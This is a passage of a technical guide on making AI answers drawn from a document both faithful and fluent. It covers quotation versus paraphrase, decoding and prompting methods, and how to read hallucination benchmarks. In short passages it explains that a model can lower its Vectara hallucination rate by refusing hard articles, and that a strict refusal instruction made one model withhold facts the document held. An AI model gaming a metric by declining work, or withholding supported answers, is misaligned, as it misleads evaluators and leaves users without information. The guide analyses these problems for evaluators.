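| Quoted | Marked quotations with a few linking words | Had GPT-4 write ten versions and kept the one with the fewest unquoted words | 57 words |
| Paraphrased | The same information in new words | Had GPT-4 reword the quoted answer | 60 words |
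| Entailed | No more information than the sources, but possibly less, with conclusions drawn | Had GPT-4 make the quoted answer more concise | 33 words |
| Abstractive | May include claims that no cited source supports | Had GPT-4 add information to the quoted answer | 38 words |

The last three versions started from the same quotations, so differences between them come mostly from the rewriting and not from the choice of sources. The researchers also tested two systems that worked differently. In one, GPT-4 answered without any sources, and Google's Vertex service then looked for supporting citations. The other was Google's Gemini app as it worked in August and September 2024.

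The 480 questions came from four sets: Google searches, similar searches with a request to explain the answer to a third-grader, medical questions from consumers, and questions that required several linked facts. Thirty-one annotators rated the answers and, for each sentence that needed a citation, judged whether its cited sources together supported every claim in it. A timer recorded how long the citation checks took.

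Fluency and perceived utility rose as the answers moved away from the sources' wording. Utility was as much as 200 percent higher for GPT-4 with Vertex than for the extractive answers. The direction is clear, but the percentage is hard to interpret. On a scale from 1 to 3, an average can rise by 200 percent only if every rating goes from 1 to 3, so the researchers presumably rescaled the ratings or counted the top marks.

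Over the same range, the share of properly cited sentences fell by as much as 50 percent. The researchers' failure counts show where the drop occurred.

| System | Sentences fully supported by their citations | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Quoted | 90% | 1.19 |
| Paraphrased | 89% | 1.33 |
| Entailed | 85% | 1.90 |
| Abstractive | 76% | 1.75 |
| GPT-4 with Vertex | 43% | 3.14 |
| Gemini | 17% | 1.00 |

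Rewording the quotations reduced support by 1 percentage point, and condensing them reduced it by 5. The largest drop came with GPT-4 and Vertex, which wrote their answers before looking for evidence. The abstractive answers lost support partly by design, because the researchers had told GPT-4 to add information and the definition of such answers allows uncited claims. The 50 percent figure therefore greatly overstates how much paraphrasing from a supplied document reduces support.

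However, failures in reworded answers were harder to see. When a sentence in a quoted answer lacked full support, it usually had no citation, which a reader notices immediately. In the entailed answers, two-thirds of the failures had a relevant citation that supported only part of the sentence, so a reader has to read the source to find them.

### The time needed to check an answer

Annotators took over 40 percent longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, and up to three times as long for sentences from some of the freer answers. The researchers compared each annotator's times with their own average for quoted sentences, so differences in reading speed did not affect the result.

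Extra citations explain only part of the increase in checking time. GPT-4 with Vertex attached about three to each sentence, but Gemini's sentences had only one each and still took longer to check than any of the five purpose-built kinds. Checking time also rose among fully supported sentences, so the increase didn't come only from people puzzling over errors.

The design favours quotation in one respect, because annotators were told in the guidelines to trust that every quotation was word for word and so only had to check its context. If a system sometimes misquotes, a careful reader would also have to compare the wording with the source. The time saved therefore depends on a program confirming each quotation before anyone sees it.

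The advantage is also smaller for whole answers than for single sentences. Entailed answers were a little over half as long as quoted ones but took about as long or longer to check in full. Paraphrased answers were as long as quoted ones, and checking them also required comparing meanings.

### When quotation does not answer the question

Quotation works badly when the answer depends on facts in separate places. One question was whether the directors of the films *La Vuelta de Martín Fierro* and *Joy Division* came from the same country. The quoted answer contained four accurate sentences identifying an Argentine director and a British one, but did not state that their countries were different. The paraphrased answer repeated the same facts in more words, and only the entailed answer began with "No".

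Worledge and colleagues reviewed 40 quoted answers to questions of this type that had received less than full marks for utility, and found that 21 of them gave the premises without the conclusion. A strict paraphrase has the same weakness, because by definition it adds no reasoning. So perceived utility for these questions stayed level from quotation to paraphrase and rose only with the entailed answers.

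Quoted answers had different weaknesses on other kinds of question. When the question asked for an explanation suited to a child, 28 of the 39 weak quoted answers were in an unsuitable style. For medical questions, 20 of the 25 weak quoted answers were too long. Someone who asked how often to check their blood sugar received nine quotations, including a description of how to put blood on a test strip.

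The entailed answer to that question is much shorter, but it shows the danger of condensing. One quotation recommended a laboratory test "at least twice a year, or as often as he recommends", where "he" is the doctor. The entailed version kept "at least twice a year" but dropped the reference to the doctor's recommendation. Testing every three months on a doctor's advice would still satisfy the shortened version, but the patient would not learn from it that the doctor's schedule mattered.

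An answer for the third-grader drifted further. The source described a church with an emphasis on shared authority, but in the entailed answer its members "work together to make sure everyone agrees". This is a new claim, because people can share authority and still decide by majority vote. Both examples come from the researchers' own illustrations of the benefits of rewriting, and they show that "entailed" describes the intended result, so the answers still need checking.

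### Later evidence

The systems in this study are from 2024, and current models would probably paraphrase better and find better citations. Nobody appears to have repeated the full comparison with newer systems, but later studies have tested parts of it.

The poor result for citations added after writing does not seem to generalize. *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation* (2025) found that methods that added citations afterwards had higher coverage than those that cited while writing, with competitive accuracy. In complex tasks, they cited about twice as many relevant sources. The researchers still preferred citing while writing when a single claim needed precise support. The low figure for GPT-4 with Vertex therefore probably reflects that combination, including GPT-4's writing its answers without sources.

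Checking time also depends on how a system presents its evidence. In *HoT* (2025), highlighting the supporting facts in a question and in the model's reasoning cut the time people needed to verify an answer by nearly 25 percent. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) tested whether rewriting an answer's justification helped people judge if the answer was right. Rewriting designed for the type of question helped, mainly because people recognised more of the wrong answers, but general rewriting for style did not.

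None of this shows whether users check the citations. Worledge and colleagues measured whether citations supported sentences, but not whether the sentences were true or whether the citations helped anyone catch an error. The survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025) describes a 2024 user study in which people found answers with citations significantly more trustworthy than answers without. If merely including a citation raises trust, an answer whose citations only partly support it may mislead users more than an answer with no citations.

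### Faithfulness adjusted for copying

Summarization researchers noticed the same trade-off earlier. *FEQA* (2020) reported that models made factual errors more often as their sentences became more abstractive. A model that appears to have become more faithful may therefore simply be copying more.

In *Faithful or Extractive?*, Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing each system with a control that copies equally heavily. They sorted the training examples for a headline-writing task into four groups by copy coverage and trained a separate model on each group. People then judged whether each model's headlines were faithful to the articles.

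| Control model | Copy coverage | Judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the least copied quarter | 50.3% | 71.8% |
| Second quarter | 60.6% | 79.5% |
| Third quarter | 73.6% | 86.7% |
| Trained on the most copied quarter | 86.9% | 89.2% |

Joining these four points gives a curve of the faithfulness a builder can expect at each level of copying. The researchers call a system's gain over this curve its effective faithfulness. The next table applies this measure to four systems. Each expected value is linearly interpolated between the two nearest control models.

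| System | Copy coverage | Judged faithful | Expected at that coverage | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% | −3.8 |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% | −0.6 |
| DAE training | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% | −1.2 |
| Selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% | +2.5 |

Loss Truncation, which drops the training examples that a model fits worst, seems to improve faithfulness by almost 4 points, but its score is only about what its extra copying would predict. DAE training, which ignores words in the training summaries that a checker marks as unsupported, gives a similar result. The selector chooses among the four control models' headlines, picking the most reworded one that a trained checker accepts. Its raw faithfulness score is lower than that of the other two methods, but it copies far less and is the only one of the three to score higher than its level of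 copying would predict.

Each score is based on 200 headlines with three judgements each, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance. The method is more useful than the scores. A builder comparing two prompts can plot copy coverage against claim precision for several settings of each, then check whether the new prompt has higher claim precision at the same coverage.

Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Tradeoff Between Abstractiveness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, varied how much a single model copied from the articles it summarized. As the model wrote, they lowered the probability of continuing a copied fragment, using a penalty that grew quickly with the fragment's length. Reversing the penalty made the model copy more. They scored rewording from 0 to 100 percent, with higher scores for summaries that shared fewer word sequences with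 the article, and collected human judgements of 10,200 summaries.

As rewording rose from 10 to 71 percent, the share of faithful summaries from a model trained on CNN and *Daily Mail* news fell steadily from 94.8 to 76.7 percent. At 50 percent rewording, the fitted trend lines gave 84.4 percent for this model and 56.7 percent for a model trained on XSum, a collection of one-sentence BBC summaries. The XSum figure is a slight extrapolation because that model's summaries were never less than 56 percent reworded, but the gap is too large for this to matter.

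Dreyer and colleagues also combined the two measures into one score, in which *F* is faithfulness and *A* is rewording:

adjusted score = (2*F* + *A*) ÷ 3

They compare this to judging a search engine on both precision and recall, since a system can easily maximise one by neglecting the other. The comparison is reasonable for research on rewording but a poor guide for answers that people will rely on. The CNN and *Daily Mail* model's score rose from 66.7 with its normal output to 74.7 with its most reworded output, even though the share of faithful summaries fell from 91.2 to 76.7 percent. For a patient, fresh wording cannot make up for a wrong dose. For answers drawn from a document, it is better to report the two measures side by side and set a minimum for faithfulness.

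### Whether the trade-off is necessary

A builder who adjusts one model's settings may find a trade-off, where every gain in fluency comes with some loss of faithfulness. Even then, changing the model, its training or its sources may improve both at once.

Several results suggest that much of the loss of faithfulness in paraphrasing comes from the method used. Dreyer and colleagues trained two models on the same collection of summaries but cut the source articles to 800 words for one and 500 for the other. At the same degree of rewording, the 800-word model was faithful 68.9 percent of the time and the 500-word model 64.4 percent. The shorter articles more often lacked facts that the training summaries contained, so the 500-word model learned to add information that was not in its source.

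Ladhak and colleagues also used human judgements to pick the best of the four control models' headlines for each article. The chosen headlines were 98 percent faithful with a copy coverage of 64 percent, compared with 83 percent faithful and 76 percent coverage for the ordinary model. A faithful reworded headline was therefore nearly always among the four. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the same judgements were used to select and score the headlines, and no automatic system has access to such judgements. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that rewording must cause errors.

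Newer work also reports gains on both sides:

- Yang, Si and Lin (2025), in *Breaking the Trade-Off Between Faithfulness and Expressiveness for Large Language Models*, found that choosing words more randomly made a small model's replies more varied but less faithful. Their own method was almost as varied as random choice and more faithful than always taking the likeliest word, though a third measure of expressiveness did not improve.
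- *BLooP* (2026) made models reuse more word pairs from the source. Faithfulness rose, and human raters saw no loss of readability.
- Long and colleagues compared answers built only from reordered source sentences with answers that a model had revised for both copying and fluency. With Qwen2.5-72B, the revised answers scored 90.5 for faithfulness against 91.7, while their perplexity fell from 34.7 to 22.7.

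The last comparison relies on perplexity and two automatic checkers, AlignScore and MiniCheck. These checkers may reward copying itself. Ladhak and colleagues found that three earlier checkers gave higher scores to models that copied more, so it was unclear whether those models were any better at rewording. The evidence is therefore weaker than a human evaluation.

Part of the trade-off seems unavoidable. Any rewording could change the meaning, and a reader can confirm that words match faster than that meanings match. Better models make fewer errors, but a careful reader still has to check for them. Strict quotation is also limited, because it cannot provide a conclusion that the document never states. Within these limits, the severity of the trade-off depends on the model, its training and how it uses the source.

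A system that only copies text cannot invent anything, but it must still choose what to copy and can leave out the sentence that matters. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers questions about research papers using only passages copied from them. Its best model had an F1 score of 53.6 out of 100 for overlap between the words it chose and those that experts had marked, while the best general language model scored 48.7. Experts can reasonably disagree about where a useful passage ends, which lowers such scores.

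### Matching the answer to its use

Worledge and colleagues recommend extracts or quotations when errors are costly and the source is already in a usable form, as when a lawyer searches case documents. They recommend paraphrased or entailed answers, checked by an expert, when errors are costly but the wording has to change, as when simplifying medical records. They reserve abstractive answers for low-risk work such as brainstorming. Abstractive answers are unsuitable for a system meant to answer from the document alone.

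They also suggest quoting the crucial words and summarising the rest within one answer, as journalists do. This suits most document-grounded systems. For the library question, the reply could give the faithful paraphrase and quote the sentence about fines beneath it. The member would get a direct answer and see the figure most likely to cause a dispute in the library's own words. The quotation must cover every detail of the claim, but Zhang and colleagues found that even recent models often fail to ensure this.

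The table applies these findings to four common uses, assuming that a program confirms every quotation and that the answer links to the relevant part of the document.

| Use | Kind of answer | Reason | Main thing to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal terms | Quoted, with the whole clause and its exceptions; a short paraphrase may follow | A small change of wording can change a right or duty | Definitions and exceptions elsewhere in the document |
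| Medical advice | Entailed, with doses, limits and warnings quoted | Full quotation is often too long to use, but a dropped condition can cause harm | Conditions for particular patients, and the strength of each recommendation |
| Simplified explanation | Paraphrased or entailed, with the original passage available | The original style may be the reader's main obstacle | Simple words that make a broader or firmer claim |
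| Multi-step questions | Entailed, with the conclusion first and a quotation for each premise | Quotations alone may never state the conclusion | Each premise, and whether together they lead to the conclusion |

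## Producing answers that stay with the document and read well

After deciding how much the system should quote, a builder has to make it answer that way. The methods below run from the strictest, where software supplies the quoted wording, to the freest, where the model writes a draft and a later step repairs it.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Software inserts quotations | Every quoted word is in the document | Numbered sentences, or control over the model's word choice |
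| The model selects evidence, then writes | Each sentence has a record of the passages behind it | Extra steps or model calls |
| Instructions in the prompt | Nothing | Only a prompt |
| Decoding methods | Nothing, though unsupported words become less likely | Access to the model's word scores |
| Draft and revision | Nothing, unless the final text must pass a separate check | Extra model calls |

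### Software that inserts the quotation

In the simplest design, the program numbers the document's sentences and the model returns numbers instead of text. When the library member asks what a late book costs, the model returns "3", and the program prints the third sentence from its own copy of the rules. The model can't change "cents" to "dollars" in that sentence because the program copies it directly. The model can still choose the wrong sentence or miss an exception, and if it also writes an introduction to the quotation, it can make a false claim there.

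*A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) points out that sentence numbers are unsuitable when the relevant text is only part of a sentence, as with the library's loan period. The model could repeat the whole document with tags around the relevant words, but this takes too much computation as the document grows. Copying only the relevant words takes less, but models sometimes change the wording.

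Constrained decoding prevents such changes while the model is writing. The model scores every possible next token, and software can rule some of them out. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes FullCite, which requires a document label and an exact quotation after each claim. Software tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a label or a quotation, and within a quotation it permits only tokens that match the document. After "Overdue books cost 20", it would permit only "cents". Developers who use a model through a company's online interface usually can't restrict its tokens this way.

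Software can find the quotation afterwards instead. In the summarization system described in *Attributable by Construction* (2026), the model supplies a claim, a copied quotation and a document label, and the prompt forbids it to report the quotation's position. A program looks for an exact match, then for the most similar stretch of text, and converts the result to a position in the original. The system can then display the document's own words, though a claim based on a faulty copy still needs checking.

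Choosing the right text remains difficult even when software guarantees the wording. Recski and colleagues tested this on 100 question-passage pairs, 53 of which had an irrelevant passage. Their small trained model found only 45 percent of the relevant words, but 65 percent of the words it selected were relevant. Mistral Small, prompted to select broadly, found 73 percent of the relevant words, but only 34 percent of the words it selected were relevant.

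The small model returned nothing for 60 passages, so it must have missed at least 7 relevant ones. Mistral Small returned nothing for 35, so it must have quoted from at least 18 irrelevant passages. For legal terms, where a missed exception can change the answer, Mistral Small's broader selection is probably the better starting point, even though someone then has to trim it.

### Selecting evidence before writing

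Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, let the model use its own words but have it choose its evidence first:

1. The model copies out the passages that bear on the question. A program searches the documents for each one and discards any it can't find.
2. The model sorts the passages into groups, one for each sentence of the answer, and puts the groups in order.
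3. It writes one sentence from each group, with its earlier sentences in view.

Each group then serves as the citation for its sentence. Showing the model its earlier sentences helps keep the answer coherent. In a check of 113 sentences, about 30 percent connected better with the preceding text when the model could see it, mostly because they referred back to people and things more clearly.

The researchers tested a version that combined the last two steps against ALCE, a method in which the model cites whole documents as it writes. Both used an early version of Google's Gemini. The table gives human ratings, with ALCE first in each pair.

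| Measure | Answers to questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences fully supported by their citations | 87.6% → 94.4% | 89.3% → 79.9% |
| Fluency, out of 5 | 4.9 → 4.9 | 4.7 → 4.9 |
| Helpfulness, out of 5 | 4.7 → 4.5 | Not rated |
| Time to check the citations | 59 → 35 seconds | 47 → 22 seconds |

Choosing evidence before writing made answers to questions better supported but slightly less helpful, and it made summaries less well supported. The model's prompt still included the text around the highlighted evidence, and the model often added details from nearby. Of 109 sentences without full support, about 42 percent had partial support, and the missing details were usually in the same sentence as the highlighted words or the next one. Extending citations to whole sentences improved an automatic support score.

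The saving in checking time probably comes more from the shorter citations than from the order of the steps. In question answering, the cited passages were about 45 times shorter than ALCE's whole documents. A system that wrote first and then cited short passages might save as much time.

The method is slower than writing an answer directly, and if the first step misses a passage, the answer may omit it too. But Zhang and colleagues found that recent models' exact quotations often support only part of the claim beside them, and a model that writes its claim from the quotation should be less likely to go beyond it. Slobodkin and colleagues tested 2024-era and smaller models, so their results don't show how much the method would improve a model such as Claude Opus 5.

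### Instructions to use only the document

A grounding prompt tells the model to answer from the supplied text alone. *sebis at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a system that answers patients' questions from clinical notes. Its prompt forbids outside medical knowledge and speculation, limits the answer to 75 words, and asks for a partial answer when the note doesn't cover the whole question. A version for the library might be:

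> Answer only from the rules below. Keep every condition, exception and limit that applies to the answer. Do not state anything more firmly or broadly than the rules do. If the rules leave part of the question unanswered, say which part, and answer the rest.

The prompt names specific departures because a general demand for accuracy made some models broaden their claims in the experiments by Peters and Chin-Yee.

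Grounding prompts work much better on some models than on others. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, prompted models to answer questions from documents that contained enough information to answer them. GPT-4o averaged 82.3 out of 100 for faithfulness on the automatic checker MiniCheck, compared with 75.9 for Llama-3.1-70B and 52.6 for Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-4o's score ranged from 91.8 on real web searches to 69.5 on questions written by experts. Builders therefore need to test the prompt on their own model and questions.

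### Decoding methods that favour supported words

With a document in the prompt, a model's score for each possible next word reflects both the document and its memory. A decoding method can estimate the document's contribution by running the model with the document and again without it, then combining the scores:

combined score = α × score with the document + (1 − α) × score without it

Suppose the model has written "Overdue books cost" and is choosing between "20", which is in the library's rules, and "30", which appeared more often in its training data.

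| Next word | Score with the rules | Score without | α = 0.4 | α = 0.8 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 5.5 |
| 30 | 2 | 3 | 2.6 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

At a document weight of 0.4, memory still counts too much and the model picks the wrong figure. At 0.8, it picks the right one. Above 1, the formula subtracts the memory score, which increases the lead of "20" from 2 points to 4. Context-aware decoding (CAD) uses this kind of subtraction, and it tends to produce heavily copied text.

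CoDe, short for Collaborative Decoding, keeps α between 0 and 1 and recalculates it for every token. Yang and colleagues presented it at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Its weight is:

α = (δ × *C*ₖ) ÷ (*C*₀ + δ × *C*ₖ)

Here *C*ₖ is the model's confidence with the document, *C*₀ is its confidence without it, and δ grows as the two sets of predictions diverge. CoDe gives the document more weight when it conflicts with the model's memory or when the model has low confidence in that memory. When the two agree, memory can contribute natural phrasing. CoDe then reorders the top candidate tokens to favour those closely connected to the document. In one example, this changes the model's answer about the length of Michael Jordan's career from the 14 seasons it remembered to the 15 given in the document.

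Five annotators compared Llama-2-7B's replies to 200 conversations. They preferred CoDe for naturalness 1.5 times as often as the usual method of always choosing the most likely word, and for creativity 5.5 times as often as CAD. They also rated CoDe's replies more faithful than the other methods' replies.

The benefit shrank as the models grew, however. The table gives the share of replies that a judge model considered faithful.

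| Model | Likeliest word | CoDe | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 90.5% | 92.9% | 2.4 points |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 91.2% | 92.8% | 1.6 points |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 91.9% | 92.6% | 0.7 points |

The 14-billion-parameter model was the largest tested, and the trend suggests that larger models would gain little. CoDe also processes each token twice and needs the model's internal values, so it doesn't work through an ordinary commercial interface.

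Huang and colleagues also contrasted two predictions, but trained the model first. They disabled 100 attention heads that retrieve information from the context, which made a model produce realistic unfaithful answers. They then trained it on faithful and unfaithful answers, each with its own marker. When the model writes an answer, their method boosts words that are more likely under the faithful marker than under the unfaithful one.

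A 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model trained this way scored 82.4 for faithfulness, about the same as the 82.3 GPT-4o scored with prompting alone. The same Llama-2 model scored 73.0 after ordinary training on good answers. The reported gains are for models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, so they don't establish that a model already as faithful as GPT-4o would improve with this training.

### Checking a draft and revising it

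Revision works with any model. The system checks each claim in a draft against the document, then has a model correct or remove unsupported ones. Revising the drifted answer this way should restore the reservation condition and delete the reminder email.

A model needs to reread the document when it checks its draft. In Chain-of-Verification, a model writes questions about its own draft and answers them separately. Huang notes in the 2026 review that the model still draws on the same memory in both rounds. In tests on reasoning problems, a second attempt without outside feedback could also preserve errors or introduce new ones.

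An editing system can raise a draft's support score by discarding much of what the draft was meant to convey. Huang compares two such systems, EFEC and RARR, that received the same evidence for the same drafts. On questions from Natural Questions, EFEC raised the support score by 12.9 points but fully preserved the draft's intent in only 16 percent of cases. RARR raised the score by 8.0 points and preserved the intent in 90 percent. Measuring completeness before and after revision would reveal such losses.

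Counting repairs and damage separately also helps, as Huang proposes for edits inside a model. Suppose 20 of 100 drafts are unfaithful, and revision repairs 12 of them but introduces an error into 4 of the other 80. The repair rate is 60 percent, the damage rate is 5 percent, and the number of unfaithful answers falls from 20 to 12. If only 5 drafts had been unfaithful, revision at the same rates would repair 3 and damage about 5, raising the number of unfaithful answers to about 7. A system that is already accurate should therefore revise only the claims a checker flags, then check the result again.

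### Copy-Paste prompting

Copy-Paste, which Long and colleagues published in October 2025, includes both strict selection and free revision, so the same tests show what each contributes. They developed it after observing that models that copied more hallucinated less. It has three prompting methods:

- CP-Order extracts every relevant sentence, and the model returns only the order in which the sentences should appear.
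- CP-Link uses the same kind of extraction, but the model also writes transitions of up to 15 words between the sentences. It may add an introduction and a conclusion.
- CP-Refine has one prompt write an answer with a lot of copied wording and another review its copying, faithfulness, relevance and fluency. The writer then revises, for up to five rounds.

The two stricter methods use a program to check the extracted sentences against the source, but it accepts 95 percent similarity, which would let through a one-digit change in the library's loan rule. Printing the matching source sentence instead of the model's copy would prevent this error.

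CP-Refine's loop can end early when a copying score reaches 0.99:

copying score = 0.6 × coverage + the smaller of 0.4 and (density^¼ ÷ 4)

This formula gives the altered quotation with the fine of 20 dollars a day a perfect 1.0, and the faithful paraphrase about 0.52. The stopping rule therefore can't detect a wrong amount made of copied words, so the reviewer has to notice it.

The next table gives each method's faithfulness and perplexity, averaged over three datasets. Faithfulness combines scores from AlignScore and MiniCheck, and lower perplexity means more predictable wording. The ordinary prompt was an instruction to answer strictly from the text.

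| Model | Ordinary prompt | CP-Order | CP-Link | CP-Refine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 77.6 / 26.8 | 87.7 / 47.3 | 89.3 / 52.8 | 87.3 / 21.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7 / 134.8 | 91.4 / 29.2 | 82.0 / 20.5 | 88.7 / 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72.5 / 115.6 | 91.7 / 34.7 | 86.8 / 33.5 | 90.5 / 22.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71.9 / 42.6 | 91.0 / 40.3 | 80.5 / 32.8 | 88.9 / 26.1 |

Strict reordering and review differ most with Mistral-7B. CP-Order and CP-Refine were almost equally faithful, but CP-Order's perplexity was more than twice as high. On the *RAGTruth* questions alone, CP-Order scored 65.6 and CP-Refine 18.5. Sentences taken from different places often lack connecting words, and a reviewer can have the writer add them. The perplexity scores came from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, so they are only a rough guide to fluency.

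The transitions in CP-Link answers can add meaning. A link such as "for this reason" can present two unrelated rules as cause and effect. When a judge model compared pairs of answers for distorted information and for false connections between separate parts of the text, CP-Link did worse overall than CP-Order with three of the four models.

Unlike the decoding methods, Copy-Paste prompting has been effective on a very large model, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3. CP-Refine takes more compute than an ordinary prompt because each round needs further model calls.

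### Training on 365 samples

Long and colleagues also trained models to copy without the elaborate prompts. They took 365 questions, each with a text, and had DeepSeek-V3 answer each question six times. Three answers used Copy-Paste prompts and three used ordinary ones. They discarded answers that scored badly on faithfulness, copying, relevance or fluency, and a judge model ranked the rest.

When a dataset supplied the correct answer, the researchers added it to the end of the best Copy-Paste response and added wrong answers to the other Copy-Paste responses. Each question produced about five pairs of a preferred and a rejected response, so "365 samples" means roughly 1,800 training pairs.

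They trained on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which minimises:

loss = −ln σ(β × [ln(*P*(preferred) ÷ *P*₀(preferred)) − ln(*P*(rejected) ÷ *P*₀(rejected))])

*P* is the probability that the model being trained gives a response, and *P*₀ is the original model's probability for it. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β, set here to 0.3, controls how much a difference counts. The loss falls when training raises the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's.

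After training, a typical response from Llama-3-8B had a copy coverage of 0.84 and a density of 10.5, compared with 0.55 and 2.7 under an ordinary prompt. Copying only partly explained the higher accuracy. When the researchers left out the added correct and wrong answers, accuracy often fell close to that of the untrained model. Leaving out the heavily copied responses also lowered accuracy.

### What the FaithEval result measures

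The best-known result comes from FaithEval, which tests models on science questions with deliberately false texts. A model gets a point for choosing the text's answer, even though it is wrong. On Llama-3-8B, the trained model scored 92.8 percent, while Context-DPO, the best competing method, scored 80.2 percent.

The comparison between Copy-Paste and Context-DPO was uneven because each was trained on questions from one of the tests. Of Copy-Paste's 365 training samples, 241 came from FaithEval, and Long and colleagues tested on the remaining 759 FaithEval questions. Context-DPO was trained on 18,000 samples from ConFiQA, and it beat Copy-Paste on all three parts of that test by 5 to 8 points. Copy-Paste still beat the methods that were not trained on ConFiQA, so its benefit extends beyond questions like those it was trained on.

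The 92.8 percent also comes from multiple-choice questions that the model answered with a single letter. When the models explained their answers in full, the expected answer appeared in 37.2 percent of the Copy-Paste model's responses and 36.7 percent of Context-DPO's. Exact matches were rare for both because many of the expected answers are long, but the advantage almost disappeared in the format closest to how models ordinarily answer from a document. The researchers trained only models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so they have not shown that the training helps large models.

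The training also helped when the texts were accurate, raising average accuracy from 90.3 to 95.7 percent across three models and four datasets. On a set of biomedical questions, Llama-3-8B improved from 75.5 to 86.9 percent where experts had readily agreed on the answer, but only from 48.9 to 51.3 percent where they had at first disagreed. Copying seems to help most when the text contains a clear answer.

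FaithEval rewards answers that follow the text, which is often what a developer wants. A tenancy agreement may set an unusual notice period, or a company's rules may contradict common practice, and the answer should then come from the document. GPT-4o scored only 47.5 percent on FaithEval, and a model that often answers from memory instead of the document would be a poor choice for such work.

Faithfulness to the document is undesirable when the user needs to know what is true and the document might be wrong. If a misprint in a drug leaflet multiplies the dose by ten, a perfectly faithful system will repeat the wrong dose.

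A system can stay faithful to the document and still warn the user about a likely error in it. If the library's file mistakenly gave the fine as 20 dollars a day with a maximum of 5 dollars, a good answer would report both figures, point out that they conflict, and suggest asking the library. The builder should write the prompt to allow such warnings and count them separately from claims about the rules.

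To test whether a system follows the right source, Huang suggests asking the same question four times: with a verified update, with a plausible false update, with too little evidence, and with an instruction to answer within an invented document. The evaluator decides beforehand which source the system should follow in each case. A system that accepts every text will fail on the false updates, a failure FaithEval would not show.

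### When the document lacks the answer

Copy-Paste relies on the text containing enough information to answer the question, and Long and colleagues acknowledge that it may perform poorly when the text doesn't. Builders therefore need a separate rule for questions the text doesn't answer.

Suppose the library member asks, "Will you remind me before my book is due, and what do I pay if I forget?" The rules list the fines but contain nothing about reminders.

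| Option | Answer |
|---|---|
| Refuse | I can't fully answer this from the library's rules. Please ask at the desk. |
| Answer in part | The rules don't mention reminders, so please ask at the desk. If the book is late, you pay 20 cents a day, up to 5 dollars per book. |
| Add labelled outside knowledge | The rules don't mention reminders. If the book is late, you pay 20 cents a day, up to 5 dollars per book. *Not from the rules:* many libraries send reminders by email, so it is worth asking whether this one does. |

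The refusal is safe, but it leaves out the fine, which is in the rules. Refusing suits questions where a partial answer could mislead, such as one about a dose that depends on a missing test result. For most other questions, a partial answer is the best default. Here it should state that the rules don't mention reminders, because "the library doesn't send reminders" would add a claim that isn't in the rules.

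Outside knowledge can help when the member wants practical advice, but only if it is labelled so clearly that the member can't miss it. The labelled sentence in the table describes libraries in general. If it claimed that this library sends reminders, it would be an unreliable guess even with the label. If users have been told that a system uses only the document, it should leave out outside knowledge, even when labelled.

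Each option needs its own scoring. The evaluator should measure claim precision only on statements presented as coming from the rules, and check the labelled statements separately for factual correctness. Huang also warns that a refusal rate for whole answers can't show whether a system handled a partial answer well. For the question above, the evaluator should check the admission about reminders separately from the information about fines.

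Some systems decide automatically what to leave out. Huang describes conformal factuality, which splits a draft into claims, scores their uncertainty, and removes the least reliable. Examples with known answers determine the cut-off. The method's factuality guarantee holds on average over similar questions, so any single answer can still be wrong. Deleting a claim can also create an error if that claim was a condition on one that remains.

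A strict refusal instruction can also make a model withhold facts that the document contains, as it did with ChatGPT-5-mini. The builder should therefore test the chosen rule on both answerable and unanswerable questions.

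## Reading published hallucination rates

In late 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 13.6 percent in one public ranking and an accuracy of 69.0 percent in another. These figures suggest failure rates of about one in seven and almost one in three. They can both be right because, although both rankings test whether a model keeps to a supplied text, they set different tasks and count different failures.

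### Vectara's ranking

The software company Vectara has ranked models since 2023 by how often they hallucinate when they summarise a text. It introduced a harder set of articles in November 2025 because the leading models' scores had become too close to separate. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model receives an article and a prompt for a concise, factual summary of at most 20 percent of the article's length. The prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge. It also supplies a fixed sentence for the model to return if it can't summarise the text.
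2. Vectara's own hallucination detector, HHEM, gives the summary a score from 0 to 1. A score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination.
3. Vectara divides the number of hallucinated summaries by the number of articles that the model summarised.

The set contains 7,731 articles from ten fields, including law, medicine, finance and sport. At that size, the sampling margin on a rate of 13.6 percent is only about 0.8 points. That margin doesn't account for the detector's mistakes, which could shift the rate much further.

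Refusals don't count in the hallucination rate, so a model can improve its result by declining difficult articles. Suppose a model hallucinates on 5 of 80 easy articles and 10 of 20 hard ones, for a rate of 15 percent. If it refuses all the hard ones, its rate falls to 5 of 80, or about 6 percent. To expose this, Vectara publishes the share of articles each model summarised, and it left models below 95 percent out of its chart of the top 25.

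The rate doesn't measure completeness either. A model that reduced every article to one well-supported sentence could have a very low hallucination rate. Vectara also publishes the average length of each model's summaries, which would reveal that they were this short, but not that a summary had left out an exception stated in the article.

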